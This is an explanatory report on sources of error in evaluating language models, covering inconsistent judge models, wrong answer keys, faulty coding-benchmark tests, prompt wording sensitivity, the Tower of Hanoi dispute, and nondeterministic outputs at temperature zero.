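
Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to contradict its own ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. They had set two points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold.

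A judge that gives the same wrong rating both times gets a perfect score on this measure, so a high score doesn't show that it is accurate. Llama3-8B gave the same coherence rating every time it saw the same wording, but a different one for a third of the summaries when the wording changed. Evaluators should measure error rates with the exact prompt and software they will use for grading. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness that sent items in batches of fifty, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, even though the wording stayed the same.

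Sampling can add more variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges running at a temperature of 1 changed an average of 13.6% of their verdicts between runs.

An earlier version of JudgeSense was withdrawn because it always listed the correct option first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. The new version shows each pair in both orders.

Judges may also give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from the criteria in their instructions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judge models compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict the verdict from the five ratings. The ratings failed to explain 26.2% of the variation in verdicts for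 GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 51.9% for QwQ-32B with reasoning turned on, and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, or about 90% without it. Ratings on different criteria were also hard to tell apart, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs.

The title claims more than this evidence supports. The judges were told to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of request, so they might reasonably give correctness more weight for a mathematics problem and style more weight for a poem. A formula with the same weights for every request would record that difference as unexplained variation. The study also doesn't compare the verdicts with expert labels, so an unexplained verdict might still match an expert's. The study does undermine any claim that the benchmark measures five separate qualities. It also shows that a stable ranking can hide unexplained variation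 in the verdicts. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the criteria appeared to explain 99.8% of the variation.

### Wrong answer keys

A perfect grader will still give wrong scores if the answer key is wrong, and it can even look like a bad grader. JudgeBench, a test of judge models, took some of its questions from MMLU-Pro. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes one of these, a calculus problem whose correct answer is 209.1 metres. The judge has to choose between responses that give 198.7 and 202.7. Both are wrong, but the key JudgeBench inherited treats one of them as right.

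The original MMLU has wrong answer keys too. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for them by running 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 of its questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where that answer differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the second.

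One of the disputed questions is how buying a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux, a human review, had already found 34 of these errors, so Yue and Vance added 29. Unanimous disagreement with a key was a reliable sign of an error, but it missed 51 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the 5,406 questions. Together, the two reviews found 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions, which matters for models that already answer nearly everything else correctly.

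Wrong answer keys can lower every model's score by a similar amount. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 keys from medical benchmarks, in which Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question and then rated the key. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and an objection stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key. The audit rejected 125 keys. Dropping those questions raised the accuracy of all 12 tested models by two to three points, and the only change in ranking was between two models that had been tied. Because a model did the audit, some of the 125 rejected keys may be correct.

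In physics, the errors were far larger. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts examine answers from leading models on several benchmarks. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the experts found the benchmark or the grader at fault in 148 of 152 cases and the model at fault in four. Fixing the grading and removing flawed questions raised average accuracy by 46 points. On two of these benchmarks, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the errors came from rule-based graders that rejected correct answers. On the third, UGPhysics, 18 of the 22 cases came from faults in the benchmark. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

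These audits look mainly at questions where models disagree with the key or with each other, so they are better at finding correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right. If a model has memorised a wrong key from its training data, its answer will match the key and the error is likely to go unchecked. An evaluator can reduce this bias by also auditing a random sample of answers marked right. The medical audit partly did this by including 60 questions that every model had solved.

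### Faulty software tests

Coding benchmarks usually judge correctness by running software tests. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a real code repository and a description of a change, then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation in July.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about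 30%. It sorts the faults into four types:

- Tests that are too strict insist on details the instructions never mention, and so reject working code.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests don't check the whole change, so incomplete code passes.
- Misleading instructions point to behaviour that the tests reject.

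*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests, for instance, require the exact class names that the original programmer chose. The estimate is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure because OpenAI also counts tests that are too easy to pass.

If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, an evaluator would have to rescore the sound tasks separately to know what a model can do. Dividing the overall score by 70% would not correct it, because models pass some of the broken tasks too. Leading models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only about 512 tasks would be sound, so at least 75 of the passes would be on broken tasks. In some of these, incomplete code may have passed because the tests covered too little. Others may be good solutions that happened to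 satisfy an unreasonable test, or solutions the model remembered from training.

Most of these faults are errors regardless of what the benchmark is meant to measure, since few evaluators want to test whether a model can guess an unstated class name. Underspecified instructions are harder to classify because working out a project's conventions from nearby code is part of a programmer's job. OpenAI therefore gave its agents access to each repository to help them distinguish ordinary ambiguity from missing information.

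### Passing tests and mergeable code

Code can pass sound tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. METR first looked at this by comparing test results with its own manual review on 18 tasks, using one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the four test-passing solutions it reviewed was good enough to merge into the project's main code. With a sample this small, four rejections in a row would still happen about 20% of the time if a third of such solutions were mergeable. The tasks were also large, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average.

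METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a later, larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The human solutions to these tasks averaged about 17 changed lines. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they were not told which patches people had written.

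The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the tests' pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment uses the correction formula from earlier in this section, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. If the true rate were 55%, the 34% in the example would become 62%, and if it were 81%, the 34% would become 42%. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty, but the gap is large enough that it probably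 doesn't depend on the exact rate.

Whether the gap is grader error depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. They recorded a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. If the benchmark is meant to measure fixing software problems, passing those patches was a grading error. Other patches worked but had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Passing these was correct, because writing mergeable code is a different and broader construct.

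The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches failed to fix the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models. Applying the same discount to every model's test score would therefore treat the models unfairly, whichever construct is being measured.

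Maintainers' demands for finishing touches explain only part of the gap. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. Using it shrank the gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 points to 23.8, with neither figure adjusted for the human patches' results. The tests seldom rejected valid solutions. Maintainers looked at failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where this had happened, although METR hadn't chosen this sample at random.

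METR leaves open the possibility that the models can write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. More elicitation might therefore remove rejections for style, which matters when estimating reachable capability. But a project deciding whether to merge patches as they arrive should count those rejections, because they take up a maintainer's time. The choice greatly changes METR's time-horizon measure. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could complete half of the tasks that take people about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

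## Changing the wording of the question and the form of the answer

A score depends on how the evaluator asked the question, even when the grader is sound and the answer key is correct. To measure this effect, researchers have to run the model again with another prompt and compare the scores.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the question. The largest difference in accuracy between formats was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, though typical differences were smaller. The sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more examples, and after training to follow instructions. A format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so testing every model with one arbitrary format may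 favour some of them.

### Twelve templates and two ways of scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, labelled the options with letters or numbers, and asked for different forms of reply, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". They scored each benchmark with a conventional method where one existed, and then with a judge model that saw the correct answer.

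On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge model, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Rankings also became more stable, as shown in the table by the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

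| Benchmark | What the conventional method scores | Conventional method | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | generated text | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | generated text | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The three multiple-choice rows compare the same four open models under both methods, but they don't isolate the effect of the grader because the recorded output changed too. The conventional method used the probabilities of the options, while the judge graded text that the model had generated. Verma's experiment showed that option probabilities can give very wrong results when the prompt and the scoring method don't match, and a template that asks for a whole sentence could easily cause the same mismatch. A simple extractor applied to the generated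 text might have removed much of the variation without a judge model.

NarrativeQA and MATH are cleaner tests because the conventional score and the judge both grade generated text. NarrativeQA consists of questions about stories, and its conventional score counts the words a response shares with the reference answer. "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference is "50 years". Replacing that rule with a judge made the rankings much more consistent. On MATH, the conventional grader simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent, and the judge brought almost no improvement. So the benefit came from recognising correct answers in different forms, which a good matching rule can also do.

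Even with a judge, the order of the four models on GPQA-Diamond changed considerably from one template to another, as the correlation of 0.50 shows. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so models of similar ability could easily swap places.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

A year later, Meta researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute about half of the variance in performance for most open-weight models, and over a quarter for commercial ones, to changes in the prompt that preserve its meaning. They made four kinds of change to multiple-choice questions:

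- Word-level changes add typos, split or merge words, insert runs of spaces, or delete common words such as "of".
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Additions include a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o reword the question.

The table shows how many points a model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell under the most harmful change of each kind. The prompts contained no solved examples.

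| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Additions | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the text looks much worse than most people's typing. Three experts and a judge model checked whether the questions still contained the information needed to answer them, and the judge model found only five failures in 2,400 questions with word-level changes. This is good evidence that a careful reader could still answer the questions.

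The check covered only multiple-choice questions. Romanou and colleagues also tried the changes on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions, and word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words into its code, writing "return numbe r" instead of "return number". A space in the middle of a name is usually a syntax error in Python, so this change probably does not preserve meaning in a programming task.

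Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure exaggerates the effect, because one swap between neighbouring models counts as an altered ranking but still leaves a correlation of 0.94 with the original. In prompts without solved examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes. Added quotation marks and added line breaks had larger effects, lowering it to 0.67 and 0.63 respectively.

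### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. Hua and colleagues measured how much a model's overall accuracy varied between templates, while Romanou and colleagues measured how often individual questions changed from right to wrong or back. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under two wordings. It gets 700 right under both, 100 wrong under both, 100 right only under the first, and 100 right only under the second. Accuracy is 80% under both wordings, so its standard deviation is zero. But the result changed on 200 questions, and those changes account for 31% of the variance in right and wrong answers.

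The human labels that Hua and colleagues collected as a check show in real data that changing the template can change the verdict on a question. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA-Diamond, only 52% did, so whether Gemma-2 got credit depended on the template for nearly half of the questions. The agreement statistics imply that between about a fifth and a third of the variance lies within questions, depending on the benchmark, although Hua and colleagues present the labels as evidence that templates have minimal impact. Romanou and colleagues found a similar share for commercial models ("over a quarter") and a somewhat larger one, half, for open models.

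The choice of changes probably explains most of the remaining difference. Hua and colleagues reworded instructions and relabelled options, but they didn't misspell half the words or put quotation marks around the prompt. Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree. In prompts without solved examples, paraphrasing lowered the scores of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* by at most 1.2 points, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with paraphrased questions. With solved examples, the largest drop was 4.3 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) likewise found that average accuracy on MMLU stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt variants. The half therefore depends on which changes are tested, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that more aggressive changes would raise it. It also includes ordinary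 variation between runs, because they ran each prompt only once.

Graders contribute too, in newer studies as well as older ones. *Brittlebench* reads the answer from a tag that the model has to write. With quotation marks and solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, while guessing would give between 20% and 25%. A model that was only confused by the questions should still get the guessing score, so many of Llama's answers were probably missing the tag. Extraction failures may also have lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces each lowered its score by 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main results. In a separate analysis that dropped questions where the extractor failed, the average drop from these changes was 2.8 points. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so this comparison is only suggestive. Having a judge model rescore *Brittlebench*'s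 stored outputs would directly test whether extraction failures lowered the scores.

Differences between models explain the least. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and using the judge reduced the variation in their scores too, from 14 points to 2 for Llama-2. So newer training didn't create the stability they found. GPT-5 is the main exception, since paraphrases lowered its score by 5.7 points. But it ran with minimal reasoning and scored lower than Qwen3-4B even before any changes, so its results are a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with full reasoning.

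Some of the unchanged prompts were apparently poor measures of capability. Qwen3-32B scored 65% on the original GSM8K questions, though Verma got 93% from the much smaller Qwen3-8B once the token limit was high enough. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%, which rose to 66% when the researchers added a persona or other extra text. The original prompt or scoring method probably missed some of what the model could do, since extra text is unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

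A firm whose customers type questions on their phones should include typos in its tests, at about the rate its customers make them. In a test of chemistry knowledge, though, typos add difficulty that is unrelated to chemistry.

### The same prompt in a chat window

Scores can also change even when the evaluator's prompt stays the same. Most evaluators send questions through an API, the interface that providers offer to programmers, but most people use a chat window, where the provider adds its own instructions and other processing. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compared the two routes for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Both routes received identical prompts within seconds of each other, and the same extractor and grader scored the responses.

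Scores through the API were higher for all seven systems, by 3.4 points on average. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of flattery. This test presents a personal conflict in two versions with the blame reversed, and a model loses credit if it sides with the writer both times. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding.

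The order of the systems changed as well. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower in the chat window (88.3% to 89.0%). The rank correlation between the two routes averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. Differences between systems generally carried over from one route to the other only when they were large. The correlation was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ran from 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%.

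The researchers then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the providers' hidden instructions reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap and cover five systems.) Changing the temperature and related sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests.

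Bad extraction can't explain the gap, because nearly every response was readable. A difference in models might explain it, since providers don't reveal which version answers in the chat window and the researchers couldn't confirm that the chat window and the API used the same one. This uncertainty hardly matters to a buyer or a journalist, because the chat window is what people use. But someone who wants to know what a particular model can do should prefer the API, where the version and settings are easier to control.

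### When another form of answer is another task

Averaging over several wordings makes sense if they all test the same thing. For this, Messing says evaluators should hold constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. A different answer format may change what the test measures, so Messing recommends treating it as a separate condition rather than as another wording to average over.

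In their 2024 paper *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, the cognitive scientists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. For example, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is more demanding than checking whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between a small model and a large one. However, the easier format isn't always the better test, as the example with the deleted speeds showed.

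### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

These issues drew unusual public attention in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, failed completely on puzzles past a certain size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

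The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A simulator replayed the moves and counted the answer as correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size where they failed, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

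*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that some answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes roughly 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. The limit for the Claude and DeepSeek models was 64,000, so they could not have listed the moves for thirteen disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all cases with more than twelve disks.

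The token limit can't explain the failures with eight disks, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version of the reply that the models failed well before they reached it. In an earlier version, Lawsen had calculated that they would run out of tokens at about seven disks. That calculation relied on an ambiguous instruction in the prompt, which told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. Rewriting the list after every move would use far more tokens, but the models didn't do this.

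Lawsen's remaining argument about length is that models chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An evaluator can check this by looking for the first wrong move, because a model that understands the pattern and stops early leaves a list that is correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so moves with ten. Stopping early doesn't produce wrong moves, so it can account for only some of the failures.

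### What an all-or-nothing score can show

Even so, a sudden drop in the score doesn't mean that an ability suddenly disappeared. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If the probability $p$ of a correct move is 0.99, the model solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The score falls almost to zero even though the model is just as reliable on each move. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for tokens.

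The results don't fit a constant error rate very well. At one error per hundred moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored well below its near-perfect result with five disks. It also made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks (before move 50) than with ten (after more than 100 correct moves). Random sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling and none at a temperature of 0. The models probably did become less reliable as the puzzles grew, but the all-or-nothing score makes the change look far sharper than it was. Reporting the position of the first mistake alongside the score would help readers distinguish the decline in reliability from the effect of the scoring.

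The grading also didn't match the prompt in another of the puzzles, which involves rearranging blocks into a given set of stacks. The prompt required the smallest possible number of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is computationally hard in general, even though finding a short one is easy. A model that followed the instruction may therefore have spent its effort on minimizing moves, which didn't affect its score.

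### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original experiment included these cases and counted every answer as a failure. This is an error whatever the test is meant to measure, because a model that correctly answered "impossible" got the same score as one that broke the rules.

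Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and kept their conclusion. Performance had already mostly collapsed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves, which answers the objection for the models they tested.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The puzzle's size was therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. A large boat lets the solver repeat a simple routine, whereas four or five pairs with a boat for three leave few legal ways across. The result also shows that a long list of moves doesn't by itself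 make a model fail.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. This kept every answer short, but Gemini still failed from about eight disks. They infer that output limits weren't the whole explanation, which seems right. But a full run with eight disks still needed at least 255 correct moves, so small error rates could still accumulate. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They had difficulty from four disks on, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

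*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also used eight disks or fewer, so that the token limit could not explain failures. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do, but they still offer useful lessons in test design.

### A program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

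The program is short because the method is simple. It moves a stack of $n$ disks by moving the top $n - 1$ to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, and then moving the $n - 1$ on top of it. It moves each smaller stack in the same way. A few lines of code work for any number of disks, while the list of moves doubles in length with each extra disk. The computer that runs the program does all the tracking of the disks' positions.

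So the two forms of answer test different abilities:

| What the prompt asks for | What the model has to do | What success doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | find or recall the method and carry it out without a mistake | that it would succeed with more disks |
| Every move, with the method supplied | carry out the method without a mistake | that it could find the method |
| The next few moves from a given position | work out a short stretch | that it could keep going |
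| A program | express the method in code | that it could carry out the steps itself |

Lawsen's result is good evidence that the models knew the method, and it is consistent with the finding that they couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves. If the models already knew the method, it is no surprise that supplying it in the prompt didn't help. The disagreement is about whether "reasoning" means only knowing the procedure or also performing it.

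Shojaee and colleagues defend their choice by comparing the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can do the work. They add that code for these puzzles is well known and probably appears in the training data, so a correct program might show only that the model remembers it. Both points are fair if the construct is step-by-step execution without tools, but they are irrelevant to estimating what a model could achieve in practice. A programmer given the same task would write code rather than list 32,767 moves by hand.

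An evaluator who wants to accept programs as answers can reduce the role of memory by changing the puzzle. For example, if the disks started scattered over all three pegs, the standard program would fail and the model would have to adapt it. An evaluator interested in execution can instead keep the answer short. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk names, gives the model a rule for finding each move, and asks for only the first 30 moves. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy and compares one long response with separate requests for single moves, where the model sees only the current position and so doesn't have to remember earlier moves.

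Removing one demand can also expose a different weakness. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models a list of the valid moves at each step of a board puzzle, which reduced the work of tracking the board. No model solved any of the puzzles. Most failures were loops, in which the model returned to a position it had already visited. In 68% of its attempts, GPT-5-mini instead kept making valid moves until it reached the 50-move limit. If tracking the board had been the only obstacle, some of these attempts should have succeeded.

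## Running the same question many times

A model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next even if the evaluator changes nothing. The usual cause is the random sampling of tokens, since one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Repeated runs often differ even at a temperature of zero.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Language models often run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If a chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds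 0.0027.

Each token's probability depends on very many such additions. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" the first time and "have" the second, and the two answers diverged from there.

The order of addition changes because a provider's servers process many users' requests together and may divide up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes Thinking Machines Lab's argument that this often causes the variation users see. The calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this variation, because the seed controls only how tokens are sampled.

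Thinking Machines Lab also wrote versions of the main calculations whose results don't depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with these versions, Qwen3-8B produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the change reduced throughput by about 61.5%. An evaluator testing a closed model can't make this change, because the provider runs the servers. Some providers don't even let users choose the temperature of their reasoning models, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

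To measure how much rounding affects scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups. Each setup used one of two types of graphics card, either two or four cards, and one of three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on two mathematics benchmarks. FP32 is a more precise 32-bit format.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
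|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. A standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best and worst setups differed by at least six questions. The two DeepSeek models vary most on AIME, probably because they write long chains of reasoning, where a small rounding difference has more chances to change a token.

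The text of a model's answers can change with little effect on its score. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers differed between BF16 setups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point.

### What greedy decoding hides

FP32 makes greedy decoding almost perfectly repeatable, but a repeatable score can still misrepresent the model. In the cyclist example, the model gave the correct answer, "12", a probability of 75% and "120" a probability of 25%, so greedy decoding answers "12" every time. If the probabilities were 45% and 55%, it would answer "120" every time. On 100 questions with the 75/25 split, the model would score 100% with greedy decoding and about 75% with sampling at a temperature of 1. On 100 questions with the 45/55 split, it would score 0% and about 45%. Repeating the greedy runs would not reveal the model's uncertainty in either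 case.

Greedy decoding also chooses the most likely next token, which may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts a problem in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the first leads to a wrong answer. Sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding never does because it always starts the first way. This may be why DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi with ordinary sampling but never with greedy decoding.

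Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the mean with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. When a model samples its tokens, a rounding difference mostly replaces one random answer with another, so averaging over runs reduces the variation from both rounding and sampling. On AIME 2024, the first model's mean accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup and 0.4 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to rounding. But with 64 runs the standard deviation was higher in FP32, at 0.7 points, so ordinary sampling noise probably accounts for much of the variation.

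A greedy score is still the right one for a product that uses greedy decoding.

### The mean, pass@k and pass^k

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly in one run. If the runs are independent, evaluators can summarise the results on $N$ questions in three ways:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

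$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

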